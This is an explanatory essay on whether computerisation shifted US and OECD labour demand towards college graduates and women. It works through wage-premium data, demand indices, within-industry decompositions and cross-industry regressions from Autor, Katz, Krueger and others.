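# Computerisation and the demand for skilled and female labour: evidence from US industries and occupations and from OECD countries

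## The question: why pay and jobs shifted towards graduates and women as computers spread

Computerisation, the spread of computers through workplaces, started in the United States with the mainframes that banks and other large firms bought in the late 1950s and 1960s, and sped up with the personal computer around 1980. Two large changes in the labour market happened over the same period. The pay gap between college graduates and other workers widened, even though the number of graduates kept growing. Women came to work a larger share of all hours, and their pay rose relative to men's. Labour economists have argued for more than three decades about how much computers contributed to either change, first using American data and then data from other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

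The timing alone is weak evidence that computers caused the shift in pay and jobs, because over the same years unions shrank, imports grew and the minimum wage lost much of its value. Each of these changes has supporters who think it explains at least part of the shift.

### Graduates: more of them, and better paid

The usual American measure of the skill premium is the college wage premium, the gap between the pay of college graduates and that of workers who stopped at a high school diploma. "Skilled" here therefore means holding a college degree. In *Computing Inequality* (1998), Autor, Katz and Krueger used census data to trace the premium back to 1940, adjusting for changes in the make-up of the two groups. The percentages below are converted from their logarithmic figures.

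| Census year | Graduates' share of hours worked | College wage premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6.4% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8% | 37% |
| 1960 | 10.6% | 49% |
| 1970 | 13.8% | 59% |
| 1980 | 20.4% | 48% |
| 1990 | 25.4% | 73% |

From 1950 to 1990 graduates' share of hours more than tripled, and their pay premium roughly doubled. The exception was the 1970s, when the premium fell as the baby-boom generation left college and graduates' share of hours jumped. After 1980 the premium rose sharply even though the supply of graduates was still growing. Graduates' hours relative to everyone else's grew by about 2.9% a year in the 1980s, compared with about 4.7% a year in the 1970s.

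The college wage premium stopped rising around 2000. McKay (2025), in *What happened to the college wage premium?*, put it at about 39% in 1980 and 79% in 2000, with little change over the next two decades. (Levels differ between series, depending on the survey and the adjustments.) McKay was describing research by Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025), whose *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* attributed the plateau mainly to slower growth in the demand for graduates. More recently the premium has fallen, from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to an abstract by José Azar, Mireia Gine and Javier Sanz-Espín reproduced in *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. They infer that relative demand for graduates has fallen, the first sustained fall in a series that starts in 1914.

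Firms kept buying computers after 2000, so computerisation cannot be linked to the demand for graduates in such a way that more computers always bring a higher premium. The early rows of the table pose a different problem, because both the premium and the number of graduates rose in the 1950s, when very few workers worked with computers.

### What wages and quantities show together

A rising graduate premium points to employers' demand because a larger supply of graduates would, by itself, lower their relative pay. Suppose that a town's employers have 20 graduates, who earn $15 an hour, and 80 other workers, who earn $10. Then the local college expands, and the town ends up with 25 graduates and 75 others. At $15 the employers already had all the graduates they wanted. If their needs stay the same, the extra five will find work only if graduates' pay falls relative to that of the others,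 to $12 an hour, for example.

In a different ending, all 25 graduates have jobs and earn $16, while the others still earn $10. At those wages, employers with their old needs would have hired fewer than 20 graduates, but they hired 25. They must therefore now want more graduates compared with other workers at any given relative wage, which economists call a rise in relative demand. The number of graduates is the same in both endings, so a rise in that number can't show whether relative demand rose unless we also know what happened to pay.

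Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, turned this reasoning into a test. They used data on about 1.4 million workers from the Current Population Survey, the US government's household survey of work. They sorted the workforce into 64 groups by sex, schooling and experience, and averaged each group's relative wage and relative quantity over five-year periods. For any two periods, they multiplied each group's change in relative wage by its change in relative quantity and summed the products. If demand does not change, the sum cannot be positive, because the relative wages of the groups that grow have to fall.

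Among the periods centred on 1965, 1970, 1975 and 1980, five of the six comparisons gave a negative sum and the sixth was close to zero. All four comparisons with the period centred on 1985 gave a positive sum. Changes in supply could therefore account for the wage movements up to about 1980, but they cannot by themselves explain those of the 1980s.

Demand for graduates may still have grown in the 1970s, because the premium also falls when demand grows but supply grows faster. When Katz and Murphy removed a steady trend from each group's wages and quantities, most of the positive sums disappeared. This is consistent with demand for graduates rising at a fairly even pace while growth in their supply sped up and slowed down. One positive sum remained, between the periods centred on 1980 and 1985, and from it they inferred that demand for women and for educated workers had accelerated somewhat.

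Autor and colleagues likewise concluded that slower growth in supply raised the premium more after 1980 than faster growth in demand did. So even if computers produced all the growth in demand for graduates, they would not by themselves explain why the premium fell in one decade and rose sharply in the next.

This reasoning assumes that pay reflects what employers are willing to offer for the workers they hire, so it is weaker where governments or unions set wages. In the 1940s, the graduate pay premium fell from 65% to 37% while graduates' share of hours barely rose. Wartime wage controls and the rapid growth of unions explain at least part of that fall, so it is weak evidence that employers' demand for graduates declined.

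### Women: more hours, and a smaller pay gap

Women's share of all hours worked in the United States rose from 35% in 1975 to 42% in 1993, and their pay rose relative to men's. Among full-time workers, women's median weekly earnings were 62% of men's in early 1979 and 84% in the third quarter of 2026, according to USAFacts' *What is the gender pay gap in the US?* (2026). Much of the gain came in the 1980s. EconoFact reports that the annual earnings of women working full-time and year-round rose from about 60% of men's in 1980 to about 72% in 1990, and that later progress was slower and less even. The Census Bureau's figure for 2025 was nearly 84%, up from less than 81% the year before, according to Rugaber's *American incomes finally top pre-pandemic levels, fighting against inflation all the way* (2026).

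In Katz and Murphy's figures, women's share of total US labour, with hours weighted by typical pay, grew by about 12% both between 1963 and 1971 and between 1979 and 1987. Women's wages fell by about 2% relative to men's in the first period but rose by about 8% in the second. These comparisons hold the mix of schooling and age fixed, so the gain does not simply reflect women staying longer in education.

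The pattern extends beyond the United States. Olivetti and Petrongolo (2016), in *The Evolution of Gender Gaps in Industrialized Countries*, found that women's share of hours rose by about a quarter of a percentage point a year between 1970 and 2005, on average across 17 countries. The ratio of women's to men's median earnings rose by about 0.4 points a year between 1970 and 2010. Because women's hours and pay both rose relative to men's, Olivetti and Petrongolo rejected explanations based only on women becoming readier to take jobs, for example because of smaller families or better household appliances.

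"Demand", though, includes anything that makes employers want more women at a given relative wage, such as a decline in discrimination. Women may also have become more productive in ways that the data miss. Katz and Murphy estimated experience from age and schooling, so they could not see that a 40-year-old woman in 1987 had probably spent more years in work than a 40-year-old woman in 1963. Another explanation, which does not involve computers, is the growth of services, where women have long been more likely to work. Olivetti and Petrongolo calculated that this growth can explain at least half of the variation in women's hours, both over time and between countries.

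### How computers spread

In October 1984, 1989 and 1993, Current Population Survey interviewers asked workers, "Do you use a computer directly at work?" A computer meant a terminal or PC with a keyboard and monitor, not a cash register or hand-held device. About 60,000 workers answered each time, and Autor and colleagues tabulated the replies.

| Share who used a computer directly at work | 1984 | 1989 | 1993 |
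|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 25.1% | 37.4% | 46.6% |
| Men | 21.6% | 32.2% | 41.1% |
| Women | 29.6% | 43.8% | 53.2% |
| College graduates | 42.1% | 58.5% | 70.2% |
| Some college, no degree | 30.6% | 45.0% | 53.1% |
| High school diploma only | 19.2% | 28.4% | 34.6% |
| No high school diploma | 5.1% | 7.7% | 10.4% |
| Blue-collar workers | 7.1% | 11.2% | 17.1% |
| White-collar workers | 39.7% | 56.6% | 67.6% |

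Computer use at work nearly doubled in the nine years to 1993, when seven in ten graduates used a computer at work, compared with one in ten people who had not finished high school. Women were more likely than men to use one at the start of the period, and the gap grew from 8 percentage points to 12. Graduates and women were also the groups whose relative pay was rising, which led economists to suspect a link.

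The survey came late, so no comparable figures exist for the years before 1984. By then, mainframes had been changing office work for two decades, the Apple II had been on sale since 1977 and the IBM PC since 1981.

Using a machine heavily does not necessarily improve a worker's prospects. A typist may use a word processor all day in an office that needs half as many typists because of it. Conversely, Weinberg (2000) argued in *Computer Use and the Demand for Female Workers* that computers should favour women even if women are no better at using them than men, because computerised jobs require less physical strength. Weinberg estimates that computers can account for over half of the growth in demand for female workers.

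### Association and effect

The wage-bill share is the part of all the pay in an industry or economy that goes to one group. In the imaginary town, graduates at first receive $300 of every $1,100 that employers pay out per hour, or 27%. When the college expands and graduates' pay falls to $12, their share rises to 29%. If their pay instead rises to $16, their share reaches 35%. Because the measure combines quantity and pay, a shift in demand changes it much more than extra supply alone does. How much extra supply changes it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily employers replace one group with another when relative wages change.

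Computers are more complementary to graduates than to other workers if adding computers raises demand for graduates relative to demand for other workers. This can happen even if demand rises for both groups or falls for both.

To look for such a pattern, economists usually run a regression across industries, fitting the best straight line through points that each represent an industry. The coefficient is the slope of the line. In one regression by Autor and colleagues, graduates' share of jobs tended to grow faster by about 0.15 of a percentage point a year in industries where computer use rose by 10 percentage points more than elsewhere between 1984 and 1993. The slope's standard error, which gauges how far the estimate might be off by chance, was 0.025. The usual rule of thumb allows two standard errors either way, which gives a range from 0.10 to 0.20, so chance is a poor explanation for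 the slope. But a small standard error doesn't rule out that the slope reflects something other than the influence of computers.

Reverse causation could explain why computer use and graduate employment rose together. A bank might hire more graduates for other reasons and then buy computers for them, in which case the computers would not have caused the hiring. Autor and colleagues raised this objection to their own results. A third factor could also drive both, such as a new line of business that needs graduates and computers.

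The best remedy would be an experiment. If a government gave cheap computers to firms chosen by lottery, any later difference between the workforces of winners and losers would be due to the computers. Economists rarely get a lottery, so they look for an instrument, a source of variation in computer use that affects the workforce only through computer use. If the winning firms also got money for training, the lottery would no longer be a valid instrument, because the training could change whom they hired.

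The first claim to test is that, as industries and occupations took up computers, relative demand within them shifted towards college graduates. The second is that the same process shifted relative demand towards female workers. Each claim can be read as an association, meaning that the shift was faster where computers spread faster, or as an effect, meaning that the shift would have been smaller with fewer computers. There can be an association without an effect. People who say that computers "explain" or "account for" half of a trend often treat the association as an effect. Typically an economist multiplies the slope relating demand to computer use by the growth in computer use, then compares the result with the whole trend. The multiplication is valid either way, but the result measures computers' contribution to the trend only if the slope measures an effect.

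## Measuring computer use and shifts in labour demand

To test either claim, economists need to measure how far computers spread in each industry or occupation and how far relative demand there moved towards graduates or women. Surveys and investment records capture only part of computerisation. Economists cannot observe demand directly, so they infer it from pay and hours using an assumed elasticity of substitution.

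### Five measures of computerisation

The Current Population Survey counts workers as computer users if they use a keyboard at work. It therefore excludes a machinist whose lathe runs on a built-in microprocessor, and counts a warehouse clerk who looks up stock twice a day the same as a programmer. Its advantages are that workers report their own use and that it covers government as well as private industry. Autor and colleagues found computer use especially common in legal services, advertising, public administration and dairy products, and rare in logging, taxi services and bowling alleys. The biggest gap is the lack of data before 1984, when the survey introduced the question.

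For earlier decades, Autor and colleagues used the national accounts, which record each industry's investment in office, computing and accounting machinery. In 41 mostly private industries, the average stock of this machinery per full-time-equivalent worker was $64 in 1970, $332 in 1980 and $2,545 in 1990, all in 1987 prices. These figures depend heavily on how statisticians adjust for quality, because a 1990 computer that costs the same as a 1980 one but does far more work counts as more investment. The category leaves out software. The data also cover only privately owned machinery, so Autor and colleagues had to drop industries with many government employees, such as health and education.

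For 450 narrow manufacturing industries, Autor and colleagues could use a third measure, computers' share of all investment. It averaged 2.6% in 1977 and 5.7% in the 1980s. This share can mislead because it rises when an industry buys fewer trucks and presses, even if it buys no more computers. The data also start too late to cover the 1960s, so for that decade they had to use each industry's 1977 share, assuming that the industries that bought the most computers in 1977 had also been ahead earlier.

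Comparisons between countries usually rely on ICT capital, which the OECD defines as computer hardware, telecommunications equipment, and software and databases. This is broader than the American machinery category because it includes telephone exchanges as well as PCs. It also does not show which workers use the equipment. The main source is EU KLEMS, a database of output, labour and capital by industry that covers European countries and a few others. According to the list of releases on the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *EU KLEMS* page, the versions published up to 2012 go back to 1970, but those published since 2016 start in 1995. The newest version, described in the Luiss Lab of Economics and Energy Transition's *EUKLEMS & INTANProd* (2025), runs to 2021. Studies of the 1980s therefore have to use one of the older releases, none of which goes beyond 2011.

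Studies of occupations need a different source, because investment records show what industries buy but not which workers use it. *Eight Decades of Changes in Occupational Tasks* (Nedelkoska, Gadgin Matha and colleagues, 2021) uses ratings from 2000, 2010 and 2019 in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. People in each occupation rate the importance of "interacting with computers" in their work from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important). To measure change since 1970, Nedelkoska and colleagues assume that every occupation started close to zero, so that the rise in computerisation equals the later rating. This is reasonable for most jobs, though less so for programmers. Because the ratings come from people who still had the job in 2000 or later, any occupation that computers had already eliminated would be missing.

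### How far the measures agree

Autor and colleagues checked the keyboard survey against the machinery data across industries. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relation between the two measures, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

| Office and computing machinery per worker | Share of workers who use a computer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Stock in 1980 | 1984 | 0.74 |
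| Stock in 1990 | 1989 | 0.77 |
| Average investment in the 1980s (log) | Change, 1984–1993 | 0.65 |
| Change in stock, 1980–1990 | Change, 1984–1993 | 0.47 |

The measures agree fairly well on which industries had many computers but much less well on where computers spread fastest, which is a problem because most tests compare changes. With a correlation of 0.47, one measure accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the other. If the disagreement comes from random error, regressions will tend to underestimate the true association.

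Some of the error is not random, however. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, can use production and trade records to estimate the total amount of each type of equipment that businesses buy, but it has much less information about which industries buy it. Becker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2006), in *Micro and Macro Data Integration*, describe how the agency fills the gap. About every five years, it draws up a capital flow table that divides each type of equipment among industries. If many industries use a type of equipment, BEA divides it according to how many people each industry employs in related occupations. For example, it assigns machine tools to the industries that employ machine-tool operators. In the 1997 table, the agency allocated 85% of new equipment investment this way. BEA's *Capital Flows in the U.S. Economy, 1997* (2003) also lists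 employment by occupation among its inputs, and BEA describes the estimates in its 1982 file as unofficial and "somewhat less reliable" than others.

An industry may thus appear to invest heavily in computers because it has many office workers. A correlation between computer investment and the share of office workers then partly reflects the agency's assumption. Becker and colleagues call the use of these data in research on occupations "rather disconcerting".

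They checked the allocation against a 1998 survey that asked firms directly what equipment they had bought. The mix of equipment in the two sources had an average correlation within industries of 0.65, or 0.83 when the types of equipment on which industries spent most were given more weight. With that weighting, the correlation was above 0.9 in 40 of 59 industries but very low in a few. The allocation therefore looks tolerable for most industries, at least in that year. The keyboard survey and the factories' own reports of computer investment do not depend on the allocation, so they are safer evidence on whether computer use is associated with employing skilled workers.

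### From pay and hours to an index of demand

Katz and Murphy's test can show that relative demand must have shifted, but not by how much. To estimate the size of the shift, Autor and colleagues treat college workers and other workers as two inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If σ is 1.4, a 1% fall in the relative wage of college workers leads employers to raise their relative number by 1.4%. If pay also equals the value of what an additional worker produces, then

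log relative wage = (1/σ) × (D − log relative number)

D is the demand index. The relative wage rises when D grows faster than the relative number of college workers, and a large σ makes the rise smaller. Multiplying both sides by σ and rearranging gives

D = log relative number + σ × log relative wage

The relative wage bill is the total pay of college workers divided by the total pay of everyone else. It equals the relative number times the relative wage, so its log is the sum of their logs. Substituting it into the equation uses up one of the σ log wages and leaves σ − 1 of them:

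D = log relative wage bill + (σ − 1) × log relative wage

In the imaginary town, the college expanded and graduates' pay fell from $15 to $12 while employers' needs stayed the same. Graduates' relative wage bill still rose, from 300/800 to 300/750. That is about 6.5 log points, where a log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm, or roughly 1%. σ, calculated from the town's figures, is about 1.29. The relative wage fell by 22.3 log points, so the second term is 0.29 × −22.3, or about −6.5. The two terms cancel, so D does not change, which is correct because employers' needs did not change.

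For the United States, Autor and colleagues mostly count "college equivalents" (all college graduates plus half of the people who attended college without finishing a degree). Between 1980 and 1990, the relative wage bill of college equivalents grew by 4.05 log points a year, and the college wage premium grew by 1.51. If σ is 1.4, relative demand grew by 4.05 + 0.4 × 1.51, or about 4.65 log points a year.

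Autor and colleagues assume a σ of 1.4, in line with earlier estimates. Katz and Murphy estimated 1.41 from annual data for 1963 to 1987, and Autor and colleagues cite other American estimates between 1.3 and 1.7. They also calculated the index for σ of 1 and 2, which they regard as the likely limits.

| Growth in relative demand for college equivalents, log points a year | σ = 1 | σ = 1.4 | σ = 2 |
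|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −1.36 |
| 1950–1960 | 3.75 | 4.08 | 4.58 |
| 1960–1970 | 3.25 | 3.52 | 3.94 |
| 1970–1980 | 4.25 | 3.95 | 3.50 |
| 1980–1990 | 4.05 | 4.65 | 5.56 |
| 1990–1996 | 2.81 | 2.97 | 3.21 |

Demand grew fastest in the 1970s if σ is 1, but that decade ranks third if σ is 1.4 and fourth if it is 2. A higher σ lowers the estimate of demand growth for the 1970s, because the premium fell, and raises it for the 1980s, because the premium rose. The two decades have equal growth when σ is about 1.09. Most estimates of σ are well above that, so demand probably grew faster in the 1980s than in the 1970s, though how much faster is very uncertain.

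Growth in demand slowed after 1990 at all three values of σ, even though computer use at work rose at an almost constant rate from 1984 to 1993. Autor and colleagues called the slowdown surprising. Problems with the data could explain part of it, because the government changed the survey's question about education in the early 1990s and redesigned the whole survey in 1994. But when Autor and colleagues used census figures for 1990 instead, growth in demand was even lower, at 2.14 log points a year with σ at 1.4.

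The evidence from longer periods is also mixed. With σ at 1.4, demand grew by 2.45 log points a year from 1940 to 1970 and by 3.99 from 1970 to 1996, an apparent acceleration around the time that computers spread. Much of the difference comes from the 1940s, when wage controls and unions held down the premium. From 1950 to 1980 demand grew by 3.85 log points a year, almost as fast as the 4.02 from 1980 to 1996. Growth in the relative number of college equivalents changed more between these two periods, falling from 3.49 to 2.49 log points a year.

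D is also a residual, so it includes everything that moves relative wages apart from the number of workers, such as imports, consumer tastes and other kinds of machinery. If the minimum wage lost value and the pay of less educated workers fell as a result, D would rise even if employers' demand had not changed.

### Change within industries and between them

Separating shifts between industries from shifts within them can help narrow down the causes. If imports close textile mills while software firms grow, graduates' share of the national wage bill rises because pay moves from one industry to another. If computers change how banks and factories work, graduates' share should rise within those industries.

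In a hypothetical economy with two industries, banks at first account for 40% of all pay and laundries for 60%. Graduates receive half of bank pay and a tenth of laundry pay, so their share of the whole wage bill is 26%. Later, banks account for 44% of all pay and graduates' share of bank pay has risen to 60%, while their share of laundry pay is still a tenth. Graduates now receive 32% of the whole wage bill, a rise of 6 percentage points.

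The part of those 6 points that comes from change between industries is the sum of each industry's change in size times its average graduate share over the period. Banks contribute 4 × 0.55, or 2.2 points, and laundries −4 × 0.10, or −0.4, which makes 1.8 points. The part that comes from change within industries is the sum of each industry's change in graduate share times its average size. Only the banks' graduate share changed, so this part is 10 × 0.42, or 4.2 points. The two parts always add up to the total.

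Autor and colleagues did this for 140 industries from 1960 onwards.

| Rise in graduates' wage-bill share, percentage points a year | Total | Between industries | Within industries | Within, as part of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 0.511 | 0.278 | 0.232 | 45% |
| 1970–1980 | 0.662 | 0.107 | 0.555 | 84% |
| 1980–1990 | 0.878 | 0.266 | 0.612 | 70% |
| 1990–1996 | 0.567 | 0.083 | 0.484 | 85% |

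In the 1960s more than half of the rise came from some industries growing at the expense of others, mainly because education and public administration, which employ many graduates, were expanding. After 1970 most of the rise happened within industries. Within-industry change also accounted for more of the rise in graduates' share of jobs, going from 27% in the 1960s to 79% in the 1980s.

The within-industry part of the shift in demand is better evidence for a change around 1970 than the overall index. Under strong assumptions, it measures the effect of technology on demand. These include that σ equals 1 and that consumers spend a fixed share of their money on each industry's products unless their tastes change or some other outside factor, such as foreign competition, intervenes. On that basis, Autor and colleagues estimate that technology raised demand for graduates by 1.60 log points a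 year between 1960 and 1970. Their estimate rises to 2.98 for the 1970s, then slips to 2.84 for the following decade and 2.51 for 1990–1996. A version of the within-industry calculation with σ at 1.4 gives 1.88, 2.68, 3.44 and 2.67 for the same periods. Both series jump after the 1960s and fall somewhat in the 1990s. "Technology" here covers any change in how industries produce things, including new ways of organising work, and the calculation uses no data on computers.

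The timing differed between sectors. Outside manufacturing, the within-industry rise in graduates' wage-bill share sped up from 0.214 points a year in the 1960s to 0.586 in the 1970s, then levelled off. In manufacturing, the annual increase went from 0.273 to 0.471 points over the same decades and reached 0.745 in the 1980s. Autor and colleagues point out that this fits the history of computing, since banks and other service firms bought mainframes well before microprocessors changed factory machinery. The match is suggestive, but with only two sectors and three decades it could easily be a coincidence.

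Weinberg decomposed the growth in women's employment in a similar way. Occupation matters more for that question because a firm's computers may affect its typists and its warehouse staff differently. Weinberg's regressions therefore compare combinations of industry and occupation.

### The cost-share equation

To connect within-industry change to computers, economists need an equation that links an industry's wage-bill shares to the equipment it uses. The usual one starts from a translog cost function, a flexible formula in which the log of an industry's labour cost depends on the logs of wages, capital and output, along with their squares and products. Economists treat capital as fixed in the short run and assume that firms choose workers so as to keep labour costs as low as possible. Graduates' share of those costs is then a straight-line function of the logs of relative wages, capital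 and output. Taking changes over time removes permanent differences, such as the fact that law firms always employ more graduates than laundries do. A typical version reads:

change in graduates' wage-bill share = a + b × computerisation + c × change in log (capital/output) + d × change in log output + error

The constant a captures changes common to all industries. It also absorbs the effect of relative wages if they move the same way everywhere, so many versions of the equation leave wages out. The coefficient c shows whether having more machinery and buildings in general is associated with employing more graduates, and d allows for the possibility that growth itself changes an industry's mix of workers.

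The coefficient of interest is b. If computerisation is measured as the log of computer investment per worker and b is 0.1, graduates' share would grow about 0.07 of a percentage point a year faster in an industry that invests twice as much in computers per worker as another. b should be positive if computers complement graduates more than other workers, but bias from reverse causation or an omitted factor could also make it positive. For cross-country work, economists can replace computer investment with ICT capital relative to output, and to study demand for women's labour they can use women's share of the wage bill as the dependent variable.

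### What can go wrong

Broad industry categories can make a shift between firms look like a shift within an industry. If "banking" includes both investment banks and high-street branches, and the investment banks grow, graduates' share of bank pay will rise even though no bank has changed how it works. The 1990 census used 236 industries, but Autor and colleagues could match only 142 categories back to 1960, and had to use just 47 for the national-accounts data on machinery. It is reassuring that regrouping the census industries made little difference to their regression coefficients, and that research they cite on individual American factories found that most of the shift towards skilled workers took place inside the factories.

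Those factory data do not include education, so the definition of skill is rougher. All non-production workers, from chief engineers to filing clerks, count as skilled, and a shop-floor technician with a degree counts as unskilled.

Outsourcing is harder to rule out. When a company moves its assembly work to Mexico and keeps its designers in Ohio, its remaining American workforce becomes more educated even if it buys no new computers. In the decomposition, this counts as skill upgrading within the industry. Domestic contracting distorts the national figures less. If a hospital replaces its own cleaners with a cleaning firm, the hospital industry seems to upgrade, but the cleaning industry grows, and the between-industry part offsets the gain. A regression across industries lacks this offset because the two industries are separate observations. To account for foreign outsourcing, Autor and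 colleagues added to some of their manufacturing regressions a measure of imported inputs as a share of the non-energy materials an industry buys.

The last problem, which also involves σ, is that the cost-share equation uses the wage-bill share without the demand index's correction. It therefore tracks demand closely only if σ within industries is near 1. Suppose the ratio of graduates to other workers rises by 10 log points while demand stays the same. If σ is 1, graduates' relative wage falls by 10 log points and their relative wage bill doesn't change. If σ is 1.4, their relative wage falls by 7.1 log points and their relative wage bill rises by 2.9, a modest error.

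For women the error could be much larger. Bhalotra, Fernandez and Wang estimated an elasticity of substitution between men and women of about 2.9 in Mexico's high-paying occupations, where the work is mostly analysis and management. At that σ, the same increase of 10 log points in the relative number of women would lower their relative wage by only 3.4 log points and raise their relative wage bill by 6.6, with no change in demand. The constant in the equation absorbs this if women join every industry at the same pace. If more of them go into offices, where computers are also spreading, b will be too high.

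## Computer use and college-educated labour across US industries and occupations

Manufacturing has the most detailed industry data in the United States. In *Changes in the Demand for Skilled Labor within U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, Berman, Bound and Griliches (1993) used a government survey of factories to study the shift from production workers to non-production workers, who count as skilled in these data. Most of the shift occurred within industries, and it was larger in industries that invested more in computers and in those that spent more on research and development (R&D). They inferred that new technology was reducing the need for production labour.

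However, the factory data do not include schooling, and Berman and colleagues did not test whether growing investment in computers could explain the faster shift of the 1980s. Autor and colleagues addressed both gaps, using education data from the whole economy and records that go back to the 1960s.

### Where computer use rose fastest

They first compared, across 191 industries, the rise in the share of workers who used a computer between 1984 and 1993 with the yearly change in each educational group's share of jobs from 1979 to 1993. The slopes below give the extra yearly change in a group's share, in percentage points, for each 10-point rise in computer use. Standard errors are in brackets.

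| Group | Slope | Slope with schooling in 1974 held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 0.152 (0.025) | 0.190 (0.029) |
| Some college, no degree | 0.016 (0.020) | 0.060 (0.024) |
| High school diploma only | −0.301 (0.034) | −0.251 (0.040) |
| No high school diploma | 0.133 (0.026) | 0.001 (0.025) |

If one industry raised its computer use by 10 points more than another, graduates' share of its jobs would typically grow by about 2 points more over the 14 years, and the share of its workers with only a high school diploma would fall by about 4 points more. Each column adds up to zero because one group can only gain share if another loses it.

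The positive slope for people who never finished high school looks odd. Their share fell in almost every industry as older workers retired, but it could not fall far in the industries that took up computers fastest, because those industries had few such workers to begin with. When Autor and colleagues compared industries with similar average schooling in 1974, the slope disappeared. The slopes for college graduates and high school graduates stayed large.

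The result was similar for shares of hours or pay instead of jobs, for men and women separately, and for changes in employment from 1984 instead of 1979. Industries where computer use grew fastest also shifted towards managers and professionals and away from clerical and service workers. Still, differences in computer use account for only about 17% of the variation between industries in how fast graduates' share grew.

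### An awkward figure for the 1960s

An industry such as advertising might have been adding graduates unusually fast for decades before it had PCs, in which case the slope would reflect a trend that computers did not start. Autor and colleagues tested this by relating the same measure of adoption, the rise in computer use from 1984 to 1993, to the growth of graduates' wage-bill share in four different periods. They used 140 industries whose definitions they could match back to 1960.

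The slope should be steeper in later periods if computers sped up the shift towards graduates, but it should be about the same in every period if it reflects only a fixed trend in each industry.

| Period | Slope per 10 points of computer use | Constant | Average rise in graduates' wage-bill share, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 0.071 (0.025) | 0.085 | 0.233 |
| 1970–1980 | 0.127 (0.031) | 0.279 | 0.554 |
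| 1980–1990 | 0.147 (0.046) | 0.287 | 0.614 |
| 1990–1996 | 0.289 (0.081) | −0.171 | 0.485 |

The slope gets steeper, but in the 1960s it was already nearly three standard errors above zero and about half as steep as in the 1980s. If computers explain the whole pattern, the 1960s slope should be close to zero, because a PC that an insurer bought in 1988 cannot have influenced whom it hired in 1965. Something else was raising graduates' share in these industries, and it may well have continued after 1980.

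If it continued at the same strength, only the excess over 0.071 could be due to later computers. That excess is 0.056 in the 1970s, 0.076 in the 1980s and 0.218 in the 1990s, with standard errors of roughly 0.04, 0.05 and 0.08 if the four estimates are independent. Only the excess for the 1990s is clearly larger than chance would produce, and it comes from the weakest data. That period starts from a single month of the Current Population Survey, February 1990, with a twelfth of the usual number of answers about earnings.

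Mainframes are an unlikely explanation for a pattern across 140 industries, though they could have mattered in banking, where they were concentrated. The industries that bought PCs in the 1980s may have been the ones that already had mainframes in the 1960s, and those mainframes may have raised the demand for graduates at the time. But office and computing machinery was scarce in the 1960s and did not become more common during the decade. At 1987 prices, the average stock per worker was $72 in 1960 and $64 in 1970.

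### Computers bought before the decade began

The timing test uses no data on computers before 1984. For an earlier measure, Autor and colleagues used national-accounts data on office and computing machinery, which gave them 123 observations from 41 industries over three decades, 1960 to 1990. To guard against reverse causation, they measured each industry's investment per worker in the five years before each decade rather than during it.

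Earlier investment per worker predicted later growth in graduates' share of the wage bill, with a coefficient of 0.161 and a standard error of 0.018. In an industry that had invested twice as much per worker as another, the share grew by about 0.11 points a year more.

Investment in new machinery generally does not appear to explain the link between computers and the shift towards graduates. When Autor and colleagues controlled for the growth of all capital per worker, the coefficient on earlier computer investment fell only to 0.138. It was 0.133 in the fuller cost-share equation, which included capital relative to output and the growth of output. Other advanced equipment, such as scientific instruments, communications equipment and photocopiers, had a much weaker relationship with the shift than computers did.

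The coefficient on computers was also similar in manufacturing (0.149) and in the rest of the private economy (0.177). The coefficient on general capital was much larger in manufacturing (0.136) than elsewhere (0.001).

R&D is harder to rule out as an explanation. Data on it exist for only 14 broad manufacturing industries, in which R&D spending rose from 1.7% of sales in 1960 to 3.5% in 1990. For each additional 1% of sales spent on R&D, graduates' share of the wage bill grew about 0.08 percentage points a year faster in the following decade. Adding R&D to the regression halved the coefficient on computers to 0.076, with a standard error of 0.044, so the remaining association could plausibly be due to chance. Research-intensive industries bought many computers and hired many graduates, and 14 industries are too few to separate the influence of R&D from that of computers.

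Using earlier investment makes it less likely that the results reflect the simplest form of reverse causation, in which industries hire graduates first and invest afterwards, but it does less to rule out long-running trends. If an industry has been hiring graduates and buying them office machines for 20 years, its past purchases will predict its future hiring even if the machines had no influence on it. The flaw in BEA's data also affects these regressions, because BEA assigns much of the equipment to industries according to the occupations they employ.

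### Factories, imports and outsourcing

Factories report their own computer purchases, so the regressions for 450 narrow manufacturing industries avoid that flaw. Here Autor and colleagues followed Berman and colleagues in treating non-production workers as skilled. These workers' share of the wage bill rose by 0.110 percentage points a year from 1959 to 1969, 0.126 from 1969 to 1979 and 0.375 from 1979 to 1989. It rose faster in industries where computers made up more of total investment, with a coefficient of 2.862 and a standard error of 0.620. At that rate, the share would rise about 0.29 points a year faster in an industry that spent 10% of its investment on computers than in one that bought none.

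When Autor and colleagues added imports, exports, foreign outsourcing, capital, output and productivity growth to the regression for manufacturing, the coefficient on computers fell only to 2.477. Many people at the time blamed foreign competition for the loss of production jobs, and that explanation is most plausible in manufacturing.

Growth in imports was almost unrelated to the shift towards non-production workers, though industries whose exports grew faster shifted somewhat faster. Outsourcing was strongly related to the shift when computers were left out of the regression, but much less so when they were included. The association with computers is therefore not simply an effect of trade, although the effects of computers and trade may overlap if computers made it easier for companies to manage suppliers abroad.

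When Autor and colleagues ran the regression separately for each decade, the coefficient on computers was 2.200 for the 1960s, 3.241 for the 1970s and 2.192 for the 1980s. The 1960s estimate has the same problem as the timing test. It uses the computer share from 1977, so it relates computer purchases to a shift that had ended eight years earlier, yet the coefficient is about as large as the one for the 1980s.

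A further set of regressions allowed each of the 450 industries its own permanent trend, which removes any steady tendency to add non-production workers. The coefficient on computers barely changed. In these regressions it measures whether the shift towards non-production workers sped up more in industries where computers' share of investment grew more between 1977 and the 1980s. This is stronger evidence than the timing test for an acceleration linked to computers, but it covers only manufacturing and only the rough division between production and non-production workers. The same result would also appear if some other change, such as a move into more complex products, made an industry buy computers and hire office staff at the same time.

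### How a slope becomes a "share explained"

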